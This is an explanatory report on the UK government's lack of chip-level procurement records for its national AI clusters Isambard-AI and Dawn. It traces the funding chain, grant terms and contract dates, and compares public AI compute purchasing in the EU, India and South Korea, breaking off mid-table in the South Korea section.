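# Tracing the chips in national AI computers: procurement records and compute governance

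## What chip provenance means in a national AI computer

Chip provenance is the documented history of who made, sold, bought, received and installed a computer chip, and when. This history becomes a public matter when a government pays for a national AI cluster, a large set of linked chips that it offers to researchers, firms or public bodies. The relevant chips are accelerator chips, which specialise in the parallel arithmetic used in AI. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. The UK's programme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), whose first two clusters are Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge.

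In spring 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received two written parliamentary questions about those clusters. Question 128826, of 21 April, was about the "volume of compute capacity" at each of them in July 2024, July 2025 and April 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on 27 April with numbers of chips (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July 2024 Isambard-AI was still under construction, and Dawn had a limited early-access environment of about 400 Intel accelerator chips. In July 2025, when the AIRR opened, Isambard-AI had about 5,448 NVIDIA chips and Dawn about 1,024 Intel chips. The figures for April 2026 were the same.

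Question 3813, of 21 May, concerned when the chips in use at each of those three points were procured. DSIT answered on 5 June that it "does not hold information centrally" on when individual chips were procured, according to the official record, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It said its delivery partners (here, universities that buy and run a cluster with government money) had bought the hardware within wider system procurements. Components came in phases to suit the building, integration and commissioning of each machine. Procurement therefore ran over a period and was "not recorded against single dates for individual components", and DSIT could not provide specific dates for any of the three points.

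This admission covers only what DSIT holds centrally, and leaves open what the universities and their suppliers hold. It also covers only individual chips, since DSIT had dates for whole phases. A contract notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement portal, refers to milestones that DSIT set in its grant for Isambard-AI, which required a first batch of more than 150 GPUs in early 2024. The department could therefore probably have given date ranges, though it could not date individual chips.

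### From chip to cluster

The number of chips in a machine depends on what is counted as a chip. Bristol has 5,448 GH200 superchips, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a government page on the two machines. NVIDIA's datasheet describes the GH200 as a module with two processors: a 72-core Grace CPU, the general-purpose processor that manages the work, and a Hopper GPU, the accelerator. The official count treats each pair as one chip, while counting the processors separately would give 10,896.

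*Isambard-AI*, the Bristol team's technical paper (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), describes the rest of the hierarchy. Four superchips make a node, which is in effect one server. Nodes sit in a rack, or cabinet, which supplies power, cooling and network connections. Isambard-AI has twelve large cabinets, each holding 110 nodes, or 440 superchips, for a total of 5,280. A smaller, earlier cabinet holds the other 168 superchips. The cluster is all the cabinets together, with their storage and the fast network that lets thousands of chips work on one job.

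A count can also cover either all the chips on site or only those offered to users. The 168 early superchips fill 42 nodes, but the Bristol team turned two of those into login nodes. UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, the UK public research funder's call for pilot users, therefore listed 40 nodes, or 160 superchips. The figure of 400 chips for Dawn in July 2024 also looks like a count of chips offered to users, since McIntosh-Smith and colleagues had already reported around 1,000 Intel GPUs in Cambridge that April. The rise from 400 to 1,024 in the minister's answer is therefore poor evidence that about 600 chips arrived in between.

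Several parties handle a chip before any researcher uses it. NVIDIA designed the GH200 and a contract manufacturer fabricated it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) was the system integrator, the company that builds chips into servers and racks and sells the complete machine. The University of Bristol bought that machine and operates it, with DSIT money that came through UKRI. For Dawn, the equivalent parties are Intel, Dell and the University of Cambridge. DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful as government* (2026) announced the newest chain, a £36 million extension at Cambridge with MI355X chips from the American designer AMD. Dell integrates the extension and the university hosts it. AMD joined the list of partners on the programme's official page, *AI Research Resource* (2026), in August. In each of these chains, DSIT funds a university to buy a computer and doesn't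 buy the chips itself.

If a government states an AI computer's speed instead of its chip count, the figure depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chips use to store each number. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits, which physical simulations often need. An 8-bit number holds little more than one, which is enough for much of the arithmetic inside an AI model. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory traffic, so the same chip can process more of them per second. Speed is measured in FLOPs per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A teraflop is a trillion FLOPs per second, a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The table multiplies NVIDIA's peak figures for one GH200 by 5,448.

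| Number format | One GH200 (teraflops) | 5,448 GH200s (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, standard units | 34 | 185 |
| 64-bit, matrix units | 67 | 365 |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 990 | 5,394 |
| 8-bit, matrix units | 1,979 | 10,782 |
| 8-bit, matrix units, with sparsity | 3,958 | 21,563 |

"Sparsity" is a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that occur in a regular pattern. The Bristol paper's headline figure, over 21 exaflops of 8-bit performance, matches only the last row, so it assumes sparsity; without it, the figure halves. In the 64-bit test that TOP500 uses to rank the world's supercomputers, the Bristol machine reached 216.5 petaflops, about a hundredth of the headline figure. Press coverage of the launch, such as insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025), gave the two clusters a combined 23 "AI ExaFLOPs", a unit with no fixed number format.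 Because performance figures vary this much, replying with a number of chips was defensible, although an Intel chip and an NVIDIA chip provide different amounts of computing.

### Which chip, from whom, when, and where now

The *provenance* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a general definition of the term as a chronology of a component's origin, development, ownership and location, and any changes to it. For a chip in a national cluster, this means knowing which chip it is, who it came from, when it changed hands and where it is now. Someone can know one of these things without knowing the others.

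A chip can be identified by its maker, its model or as an individual unit. The minister's reply gives the maker and the government's page on the clusters gives the model, but identifying the unit requires a serial number or some other unique identifier. Isambard-AI's cabinets allow a technician to remove a blade, the tray that carries the nodes, while the rest of the system keeps running. If a faulty superchip leaves the building and a new one replaces it, the total stays at 5,448. The April 2026 count, "unchanged from launch", therefore doesn't show whether any chips have been swapped.

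The question "from whom" also has more than one answer, because Bristol bought from HPE while the chips inside came from NVIDIA. UK policy gives buyers little reason to trace the supply chain further on grounds of nationality. DSIT stated in a separate answer on AI infrastructure, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, that procurement decisions rest on value for money, security and performance, not on where suppliers come from. The security criterion might still justify tracing components.

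The best records of where a chip is now are likely to be local. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe a management system at the Bristol site that keeps a database of equipment and links it to the space, power and cooling it uses. The database may not track individual superchips, but it is a far better starting point than anything in Whitehall. Records will also be needed after the machine is decommissioned, to show where the equipment went, because HPE's contract commits it to recycling over 90% of it within the UK.

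Good records in one organisation are of limited use to another unless someone passes them on. A US federal security control, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04*, advises organisations to consider procedures for passing records on and for preventing unauthorised changes to them. Nothing in DSIT's answer suggests that the universities handed over chip-level records, or that DSIT asked for them.

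### Several correct answers to "when was it procured?"

DSIT could not answer the question "when", which is difficult partly because one chip can have at least seven dates. The last column of the table below is a judgement about who would normally hold the record of each date.

| Date | What happens | Who is best placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The factory finishes the chip | Chip designer and its manufacturer |
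| Order | The university orders a system; the integrator orders chips | University for the first, integrator for the second |
| Shipment | The goods leave the seller, often for another country | Seller, carrier, customs |
| Delivery | The goods reach the site | University |
| Installation | Engineers fit the hardware and power it up | Integrator and university |
| Acceptance | The buyer formally confirms that the system works as contracted | University |
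| First use | A user's first job runs | Operator of the cluster |

The first 168 superchips at Bristol, one phase of a larger contract, show how far apart these dates can be. The university awarded the contract to HPE in mid-October 2023. The modular data centre that houses the chips arrived on 11 March 2024, installation of the computing equipment began the next day, and the machine powered up on 26 March. Alam (2025), in slides on the Bristol facility, puts both arrival and acceptance in March 2024, which seems inconsistent with an official answer that described Isambard-AI as under construction that July. The team expected its first users in May or June. Even "first use" is ambiguous, because the superchips had already run as a complete system at the factory and the engineers in Bristol were repeating the test.

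Bristol procured those chips in October 2023 if procurement means the contract, and in March 2024 if it means taking possession. The other 5,280 superchips have the same contract date, but every later date is different, and TOP500 gives 2025 as the installation year of the Bristol machine. The gap between order and delivery is also unpredictable. SiliconANGLE's *HPE misses revenue targets as AI server sales slide on customer delays* (2025) reported that customers' delays had reduced HPE's sales of AI servers that autumn.

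There is a less obvious point about the order date. A contract for a system commits the seller to a quantity of a certain model, and some of the chips that eventually fill the order may not exist on the day of signature. An order date belongs to a quantity. Manufacture, shipment and installation happen to particular units, and only there can a chip-level record begin. On the contract reading, then, DSIT could have given one date per contract and been right about every chip in it. On any other reading it would have needed records from the universities or their suppliers. (Dates slip easily even in short documents: question 3813 refers to the "Answer of 21 April", which is the day the earlier question went in, six days before the reply.)

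### Who would want to know

Neither parliamentary answer explains why the dates might matter, but they have three clear uses. The first is checking whether a shipment needed an export licence, since export rules change and the requirement can depend on the chip model, the quantity, the recipient and the rules in force on the day. The second is auditing, because auditors want to match payments to goods that arrived and are still there, and the government expects to have put about £350 million into Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. The third is verification, which means checking claims about what computing was used for. If a lab or a state declares how much computing a training run took, an inspector can test that declaration only with some idea of which chips exist and where they are, because a chip missing from the records could be used for computing that is also unrecorded.

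Someone who runs a research service could fairly reply that chip provenance is not their problem, because users get computing time. One AIRR access call, reposted by Startup Networks, offers each project up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, which is four or five GPUs running day and night. It makes no difference to the user which GPUs those are or when they arrived. The government's evaluation also looked at the service as a whole. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultancy London Economics examined how quickly the facilities were set up ("remarkable"), how many projects they served (414 from 43 universities), what users gained and whether capacity met demand. A companion study measures future demand in hours on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Age does matter to such a service, as Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking between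 November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. But knowing the year for the whole machine is enough to plan a replacement.

That reply seems partly right. Keeping a record for every chip takes staff time, and deliveries spread over months are normal when building a large computer. But system totals are reliable only if the counting was accurate, and they cannot reveal a swap or a removal. Leaving the detail with delivery partners also works only while someone in central government knows whom to ask. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that DSIT's functions would be split among other departments, with AI strategy going to the Cabinet Office. The AIRR evaluation was published under the new business and science department. The next machine will raise the same difficulty. In a notice seeking a host site, DSIT planned to use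 delivery partners again, with a first phase going live in early 2028 and a second in the 2029–30 financial year.

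## How the UK bought its national AI chips in phases through universities

DSIT lacks the purchase dates largely because the money passed through several organisations. For Isambard-AI, it went from the Treasury to DSIT, then to UKRI, the University of Bristol, HPE and finally NVIDIA. Each handover produced its own documents, which normally stay with the two parties. Documents from the first handovers record sums of money, those from the middle ones record systems and quantities, and only those from the last ones are likely to identify individual chips.

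### From a first phone call to a £176 million contract

In spring 2023 the review *The Future of Compute* recommended a national AI Research Resource, and the government responded with a £900 million fund for supercomputing. At the start of July, supercomputer operators were asked whether any could house and power a large AI machine within twelve months. The University of Bristol could, because it was already building Isambard 3, a smaller, CPU-based machine, and had five megawatts of power available at a science park on the edge of the city. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues recall that the university proposed 3,000 GPUs in mid-July. DSIT held its first call with them on 18 August, and a few weeks later it asked for the largest machine that five megawatts could run.

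The government announced the award on 13 September 2023, and the university asked for bids the same day. It could move that quickly because it used a framework agreement set up by the Southern Universities Purchasing Consortium. Under a framework agreement, a group of buyers vets a panel of suppliers once, and each buyer can then run a short competition among them. Panel members had two weeks, until 5pm on 27 September, to design and price a national supercomputer. Only HPE, which was already supplying Isambard 3, submitted a bid. The university finished evaluating it on 2 October.

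The public record of this purchase is a nine-page Find a Tender notice of 10 November. It values the contract at £175,875,000 before VAT and lists 18 requirements, ranging from the main GPU system and its storage to backup power, five years of support, staff training and eventual decommissioning. The only quantity of chips it gives is "150+ GPUs" for the first batch. It does not mention NVIDIA, the GH200 or the total of 5,448. Its product code, 44316400, is for ironmongery rather than computer hardware, so a search under the codes for computers would miss it.

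The missing total is understandable, because the suppliers worked out the final chip count when they answered the tender. Bristol asked for an AI system with at least 3,000 AI processors that would fit within five megawatts, and HPE and NVIDIA calculated that they could fit in 5,448.

The contract date is also uncertain. One field of the notice gives it as 18 October 2023, but the text of the same notice, written more than three weeks after that date, describes the contract as "ready for signature". On 18 October the university had sent its standstill letters, which tell the panel the result and begin a pause in which a supplier can object. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues also report that it took under four months to get from signature to a running machine. The first phase powered up on 26 March 2024, so the signature would have come in late November at the earliest. To give Parliament a single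 date for the whole contract, DSIT would have had to choose between the award and the signature.

### Which documents identify a chip

The table lists the chain from top to bottom. Its first and last rows, and the delivery paperwork in the fourth, are inferences from ordinary commercial practice. The rest comes from published documents.

| Handover | Main documents | Who holds them | What they identify |
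|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury to DSIT | Budget approval | Treasury and DSIT | A sum for a programme |
| DSIT to UKRI | Agreement of 23 October 2023 | DSIT and UKRI | Funding and its permitted purpose |
| UKRI to Bristol | Grant offer letter with schedules | UKRI and Bristol | A system, with quantities for two phases |
| Bristol to HPE | Request for proposals, contract, invoices, delivery and acceptance papers | Bristol and HPE | A system and its parts; perhaps serial numbers on delivery |
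| HPE to NVIDIA | Purchase orders, invoices, packing lists | HPE and NVIDIA | Models and quantities; probably serial numbers |

The quantities in the third row come from the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, the grant's project description, which the university has published. It provides for 168 AI accelerators in phase 1 and "approximately 5,300" in phase 2, without naming a maker or model. UKRI therefore had a rough count for each batch from the start, and the phase 2 figure was 20 too high.

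*Schedule 4* also gives 23 October 2023 as the date of the agreement under which Treasury money reached UKRI. By then Bristol had evaluated HPE's bid and sent out the result. A buyer working at that pace would probably have focused on whether the machine could arrive in time and given chip-level paperwork a low priority.

The last row may be less informative than it appears. HPE builds machines for many customers and may well order chips in bulk, assigning them to a particular machine only during assembly. In that case, no purchase order would mention Bristol. HPE could more easily have listed the exact units going to Bristol when it factory-tested the 168 phase 1 superchips.

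### Planned dates and actual dates

The grant divided the work into phases because it treated the machine as "experimental development", and it set a date for each.

| Milestone | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 delivered and operational | 31 March 2024 | Powered up on 26 March 2024; first users expected in May or June |
| Phase 2 delivered and operational | 30 September 2024 | Testing continued into July 2025 |
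| Research begins, after final acceptance | December 2024 | AIRR launched in July 2025 |

Phase 1 met its deadline only if "operational" means switched on rather than open to researchers. On 14 January 2025 UKRI opened a call for early users of both Isambard-AI and Dawn "as part of their testing phase". A later call, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025), closed on 7 July and described Isambard-AI as entering its next phase of testing. Phase 2 was clearly late, as the launch that month came more than nine months after the date set in the grant. The grant had recognised that factors outside the university's control might slow the installation.

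The delay could also affect how long the grant lasts. The grant is meant to fund five years of operation from final acceptance, and its end date of December 2029 assumes acceptance in December 2024. If acceptance came in mid-2025, the five years would run to mid-2030, and the university would need part of the optional sixth year.

Dawn's public documents give less detail. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* names the chip, Intel's Data Centre GPU Max 1550, and describes the machine as a "close partnership" between Cambridge, Intel and Dell, which doesn't make clear who sold what to whom. It gives no contract date, delivery schedule or separate price for Dawn.

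Sources also give several starting dates for Dawn. ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK’s most powerful supercomputers* puts its launch in 2023. The Bristol team wrote in April 2024 that Dawn was coming online and should enter production later that year. UKRI was still looking for test users in January 2025, and the AIRR service opened that July. As at Bristol, these dates may mark different stages.

The cost is also hard to establish. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's listing of public contracts, describes AIRR as a £250 million project made up of the two machines. The later government estimate of about £350 million covers the period to 2030. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put Isambard-AI alone at over £300 million, including running costs. There is no good reason to assume that the last two figures cover the same things, so the difference between them, under £50 million, is not a reliable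 estimate of Dawn's cost.

### What the university must keep, and who can ask for it

The University of Bristol may hold much of the information that DSIT lacks, and UKRI has a right to ask for it. The university's *Schedule 1* reproduces part of the grant terms, which let UKRI inspect "any financial or other records" that it reasonably needs to check that the university spent the grant properly. UKRI can also have the university request information from third parties, as far as its contracts with them allow. The terms define a third party as anyone to whom the university directly passes grant money. HPE appears to qualify, but NVIDIA doesn't, because its money comes from HPE.

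Another, broader clause requires the grant holder to make "all reasonable efforts" to respond to UKRI's requests for information about the project, even after the grant has ended. The terms define the project to include procuring and installing the machine, so UKRI could ask about delivery dates without suspecting any misspending. DSIT could therefore have sought the dates through UKRI when the parliamentary question arrived, though it had only about two weeks to reply.

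It is harder to establish what Bristol must record about the equipment, because the university published only an excerpt of the terms, which omits clauses 9 to 13. In UKRI's *UK Research and Innovation fEC Grants Standard Terms and Conditions of Grant* (2023; "fEC" stands for full economic cost), clause 9 covers equipment and clause 10 covers financial reporting. The omitted clauses probably dealt with the same subjects, but UKRI adapted the terms for Isambard-AI, so the details may differ.

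The standard terms at least show what a university normally owes its funder. In the current version, UKRI requires universities to:

- register new equipment that costs over £138,000, or £115,000 before VAT, on a national database;
- get approval before transferring ownership of equipment during the grant;
- report when the need for the equipment falls substantially;
- keep accounting information for the current financial year plus six more after submitting the final expenditure statement.

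If a similar retention rule covers Isambard-AI and the grant ends in December 2029, the accounts should be kept until about 2036. Until then, they could be used to answer questions about payments.

Universities can meet these duties without recording individual chips. A single entry for a whole supercomputer satisfies the first duty. The entire Isambard-AI contract works out at about £32,300 per superchip, far below the threshold, and that includes a share of the data centre. Retained accounts won't identify individual chips either if the invoices list only systems or cabinets.

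The contract with HPE is a more promising place to look. Bristol tailored the framework's standard terms for this purchase, and the notice describes the changes only as "non-substantial". If the contract required HPE to provide serial numbers at acceptance, the university should have a list. Otherwise it would have to rely on its own asset database, the software that manages the machine, or HPE's service records.

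British research funding normally keeps DSIT at a distance from the hardware. According to the National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), UKRI spent £1.17 billion on research infrastructure in 2024–25, while DSIT gave out £68.9 million in direct infrastructure grants over three years. The auditors found that UKRI had no specific guidance on monitoring infrastructure performance, and DSIT told them that the lack of a consistent approach made the whole landscape harder to understand. These findings concern results more than equipment lists, but a department that has trouble comparing what its facilities achieve is also unlikely to have their hardware's serial numbers readily available.

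### Why an invoice doesn't lead to a chip

Suppose an auditor finds an Isambard-AI invoice in the university's accounts and wants to know which chips it paid for. If the invoice covers a phase or a milestone, it will probably include much besides chips. The notice pairs the first GPU delivery with site preparation, because both had to happen in early 2024 to meet DSIT's milestones. A payment for that stage could have covered concrete as well as processors. The phase 1 cabinet also went into the data centre HPE was supplying for Isambard 3, so two machines shared a building and its cooling equipment. (Isambard 3 has its own counting problem: McIntosh-Smith and colleagues give it 368 superchips in one passage and 384 in a table.)

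Bundled pricing makes this worse. The £32,300 average per GH200 also covers storage, networking, software and years of support, and the notice gives only one total for all 18 requirements. Even an itemised invoice might not help much, since a seller can discount the chips and recover the money on support, or do the reverse. The totals also vary with what they include. Adding 20% VAT to the contract gives £211 million, which may be how the Bristol team arrived at "over £200M" for the hardware, data centre and plant.

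The chips can also change between order and delivery, because a buyer of new hardware will often accept an equivalent or better part if the planned one is late. When Bristol ran its tender, the H100 was the most capable GPU with mature software, while the GH200 was a newer product that the team expected to perform well and use less energy. Bristol received the GH200s in its design, so there is no sign of a substitution there. After a substitution, the original order lists chips that never arrived, and an auditor would need the contract amendment or the delivery note to identify the chips that did.

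Even if the delivery matches the order, later repairs can change which chips are in the machine without appearing in the purchase records. Bristol's contract included five years of support, so HPE could replace a faulty superchip without a new purchase. If 1% of the superchips needed replacing each year (an invented rate, for illustration), that would mean about 54 replacements a year and 270 over five years. The machine would have used about 5,720 different superchips, though never more than 5,448 at once. The accounts would show only the 2023 purchase, so HPE's repair log would be the main record of which superchips had been installed or removed.

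An auditor could rebuild the link by matching the invoice to a delivery note, the delivery note to a list of serial numbers, and that list to the repair log. At least two organisations probably hold these documents, and if any document is missing, the auditor has only a total.

### The case for letting universities buy

The arrangement's most obvious advantage is speed. Bristol had phase 1 powered up less than nine months after operators were first canvassed. In Salmon's account of the official evaluation, the consultants compared AIRR's set-up favourably with the multi-year timescales typical of government infrastructure. By contrast, the National Audit Office reports that DSIT and UKRI took so long to replace ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, that it may close 13 months before its successor can start.

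The university also had knowledge that a Whitehall department would have had to bring in from outside. Its team had already found a site with power and cooling, and had learned from Isambard 3 how to install a supercomputer in a prefabricated data centre. Planning permission at the science park took eight weeks, at most half as long as it would have taken in the city centre. EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, also sees benefits in involving the operator. It is taking part in the procurement of a national supercomputer for the first time, and hopes that this will bring a better service and a quicker move from installation to use (EPCC, 2026).

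This approach also had drawbacks. Two weeks is very little time to design a £176 million system, and HPE had the advantage of already working on the site. The notice gives no reason why the other panel members didn't bid, but a longer competition might have attracted a second bid. The full machine was also late, although 22 months from announcement to launch was still quick compared with ARCHER2's replacement.

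On balance, the case for expert buyers seems strong, at least when the government wants a machine quickly, but it doesn't explain the gap in DSIT's records. A university team capable of specifying the liquid cooling for 5,000 processors could also have forwarded a delivery list, and the project's speed would not have prevented UKRI from asking for one at acceptance.

### How later purchases change the record

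Cambridge's next machine was also bought through the university, but its funding is harder to trace. The £36 million extension of Dawn, announced in January 2026, became a separate supercomputer called Zenith. The University of Cambridge says that it designed and operates Zenith, that AMD and Dell built it, and that DSIT and UKRI both funded it. The original announcement, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, gave the sixfold increase in power but not the number of chips. It also presented the new hardware as part of Dawn, so a later reader could easily count the same chips under both names.

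A second grant may have helped pay for Zenith, which serves both AI and simulation users. ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research* reports that UKRI was putting £76 million into new systems at four universities, including Cambridge. The amounts for the other three leave about £19 million for Cambridge. If that money went into the same machine as the £36 million, the university may never have needed to separate the chips bought with the AIRR budget from the rest.

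The roles are divided differently for Sunrise, a supercomputer for fusion research. According to *SUNRISE*, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the energy department paid the £45 million, UKAEA owns the machine and Cambridge operates it. Unlike Zenith's, Sunrise's public record gives the number of GPUs, which is 672. They are AMD MI355Xs in Dell servers that hold eight each, which works out at 84 servers.

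Zenith and Sunrise have the same underlying design, chip model and operator, but different owners. If Cambridge ever moved a spare chip from one machine to the other, only a record with a serial number would show the move. Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* lists DSIT among Sunrise's partners, but the money came from outside DSIT's chain of grants, so a search of DSIT's files could miss all 672 of Sunrise's chips.

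With cloud computing, the government no longer buys chips. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025) set out plans for a contract worth up to £250 million over up to four years. That matches the original budget for both Isambard-AI and Dawn. Researchers would get a baseline amount of computing through the existing AIRR website and could use more GPUs when they needed them. DSIT intended to sign with a single company, which would manage subcontracts with several cloud providers. The November 2025 notice gave an estimated start date of May 2026, but in late July DSIT was still describing the cloud service as a future addition.

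This puts another company between the government and the hardware. A cloud provider might have bought its chips years before AIRR existed, and could use the same chip for a university and a bank on the same day. That chip would have no government procurement date, because the government never procured it. DSIT would have better information about use, however, since the contract must include monitoring and reporting of what AIRR's users consume. A smaller scheme in July 2026 also relied on cloud providers. *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 of cloud credits per project to spend with approved providers, so its natural records are of credits and projects.

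Central government is taking back part of the purchasing for the £750 million heterogeneous supercomputer, which will combine several kinds of chip. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the notice seeking a host for the machine, divides the budget into three parts. The first £150 million is for an advanced market commitment, a promise to buy new technology if it meets agreed requirements, and will pay for novel chips that specialise in inference (running AI models after training). A further £250 million will buy more specialised hardware for the second phase. The remaining £350 million covers equipment from established vendors, the data centre and its infrastructure.

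DSIT planned to award the £150 million commitment itself in the summer of 2026. As a direct party to a contract for AIRR hardware, it would know the supplier, date and terms without asking a university. The notice does not specify who will sign the contracts for the other £600 million, and DSIT reserved the right to decide the final delivery and funding arrangements.

Even with central purchasing, the host site would hold part of the record. DSIT asks prospective hosts how they would help to install, integrate and test the novel hardware, so the host's staff will probably unpack it and see which units arrived. The application form has fifteen questions, none about how the host would keep an equipment register. ISO 27001, one of the security standards DSIT wants, includes an inventory of assets among its controls. But a host can qualify with a credible plan to obtain the certification by December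 2028, and the first phase should go live early that year. Unless DSIT adds a separate requirement, the first chips could run for months before the host has to show anyone an inventory.

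## How other countries buy public AI computing and what records result

What a government can find out about a chip depends largely on who owns it and what the government has to check before paying. In the UK, universities buy the AIRR machines, so a minister has to ask a university when a chip arrived. Other governments would have to ask different organisations. The EU's supercomputing body signs for and owns its machines. India subsidises time on chips that companies own. South Korea pays for chips and places them with cloud companies. In the United States, national laboratories host the big public machines, and a separate programme pools computing from several owners.

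### The EU buys and owns JUPITER

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), created in 2018, buys supercomputers with EU and national money. Its best-known purchase is JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany. The announcement, EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023), names EuroHPC JU as the owner and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre as the operator. EuroHPC JU was to pay half of the €273 million budget, and the German research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia a quarter each.

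Three bodies fund JUPITER, but only EuroHPC JU signed the contract. Its award notice, *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of JUPITER Exascale Supercomputer* (2023), dates the contract to 29 September 2023 and records two tenders. The notice uses the product code for supercomputers, so a search by that code would find it but would miss Bristol's notice.

The notice contains no chip model, chip count or delivery date. EuroHPC JU chose its supplier through a competitive dialogue, in which the buyer discusses possible designs with bidders before they make final offers. The notice describes the machine by what it should do well and includes an option worth up to €20 million for energy-saving changes, so the final hardware could legitimately differ from the basic design. The announcement names SiPearl's Rhea as the processor for the general-purpose part of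 the machine. For the main module, it lists only NVIDIA technology, without a model, and it gives early 2024 as the start of installation.

The chip count comes from later sources. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), which documents the evidence for large clusters, lists 23,536 GH200s for JUPITER, over four times as many as Isambard-AI has. Nobody could have worked out the count from the contract price. If the €273 million contract paid for all of the chips, the price was about €11,600 per GH200, roughly a third of the Bristol figure. Bristol's contract included a data centre, which probably explains some of the difference.

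Readers also have to match the supplier's name between the notice and the announcement. The notice lists Bull GmbH and ParTec AG as the contractors, while the announcement names ParTec and Eviden, the advanced computing business of the French company Atos.

Neither document specifies whether the suppliers must report delivery dates or serial numbers. The contract or EuroHPC JU's own asset rules could require this. As the buyer, EuroHPC JU can at least ask its contractor directly, whereas DSIT would have to go through UKRI and a university. But EuroHPC JU is based in Luxembourg and the chips are in Jülich, so the operator and the maintenance contractor would normally learn of a replacement first.

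The same distance will apply to newer machines. In July EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a contract with E4 Computer Engineering for MeluXina-AI, which LuxProvide will operate in Luxembourg. In August EuroHPC JU (2026) announced another with Bull for LUMI-AI, which will go into a data centre in Kajaani, Finland.

### India pays for hours

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees. It originally aimed to make 10,000 GPUs available, according to the electronics and IT ministry, MeitY (2025). In August 2024 the ministry invited companies to apply for empanelment, a place on a list of approved suppliers, instead of setting out to buy the GPUs itself. IndiaAI's tender page, *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024), gives a contract term of 36 months.

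IndiaAI pays for the services that approved projects use, up to the approved subsidy, according to the tender document quoted in Business Standard's *Govt invites bids to empanel AI infra providers under Rs 10,372cr mission*. The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* reports that the government does not fund the purchase of the GPUs and only offers users a discount. The providers obtain the hardware themselves, so they have the invoices that could date a chip.

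India publishes much more about prices than the UK or the EU. An annex from the government's press office, PIB, lists the lowest bid for each type of chip. For example, Jio Platforms offered an hour on one AMD MI300X for 210.28 rupees, against a market price of 378 rupees. The notices for Isambard-AI in the UK and JUPITER in the EU give no unit prices.

IndiaAI's official list breaks down 45,081 chips by 14 providers and 13 types, including 16,496 NVIDIA H100s, 7,916 H200s, 8,192 of the newer B200s and 5,548 Google Trillium chips. It does not include delivery dates, sites or serial numbers.

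Some of its entries look more like offers than a count of hardware. Three providers list exactly 1,000 chips each. Four each list 100 Trainium 1 and 200 Inferentia 2 chips, both types made by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Two others name Google Cloud as the company behind their service and list 304 H100s each. These could be separate sets of chips, or several companies could be reselling the same capacity; serial numbers would show which. If they are reselling the same capacity, the list overstates the total by up to 900 AWS chips and 304 H100s.

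The list also doesn't show which chips are running. In June 2025 providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reports that NxtGen had installed 51% of its promised chips and Cyfuture 4%. The mission's head, Abhishek Singh, met with the providers that month to review installation, so the mission was evidently collecting progress reports, at least as totals or percentages.

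A year later, Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* used different wording, reporting that more than 45,000 GPUs had been "onboarded" by June 2026. That agrees with the total on the official list, which includes 8,192 B200s from Yotta Data Services, or 18% of the list. The State of AI Report found no confirmation that Yotta had installed those B200s, so "onboarded" may mean little more than that a GPU is on the list.

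These published lists, prices and progress figures do not set out any duty to report serial numbers or delivery dates. The obvious places to look for one are the tender document and its four published corrections, then the agreements with each provider. IndiaAI may well receive details that it does not publish.

India is also buying some hardware outright. Singh told The Indian Express that the government had issued a tender for GPUs to run its own AI workloads, which must stay on government-owned infrastructure. The news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) mentions an order for a 1.1-exaflop AI system. The state should have ordinary purchase records for these machines, so a future Indian minister might easily be able to date some public chips but be unable to date others.

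### South Korea places chips with cloud companies

South Korea's government pays for the chips, and cloud companies house and run them. In the first round, in 2025, the companies ordered the chips and the government covered the purchase costs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NHN, Naver Cloud, Kakao, and Coupang Join Bidding for '10,000 GPU Operation'*. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) got the right to use the chips, according to the same paper's *Government to Begin Advanced GPU Services as Early as October*, but the companies could keep some for themselves to help with their data centre costs.

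That round bought 10,080 B200s and 3,056 H200s for 1.46 trillion won, DigitalToday reports. Naver Cloud took the H200s, while NHN Cloud and Kakao took the B200s. How many of the 13,136 chips are public depends on how one treats the companies' share:

| Company | Chips in the first round | For public use | For the company |
|---|---|---|---|
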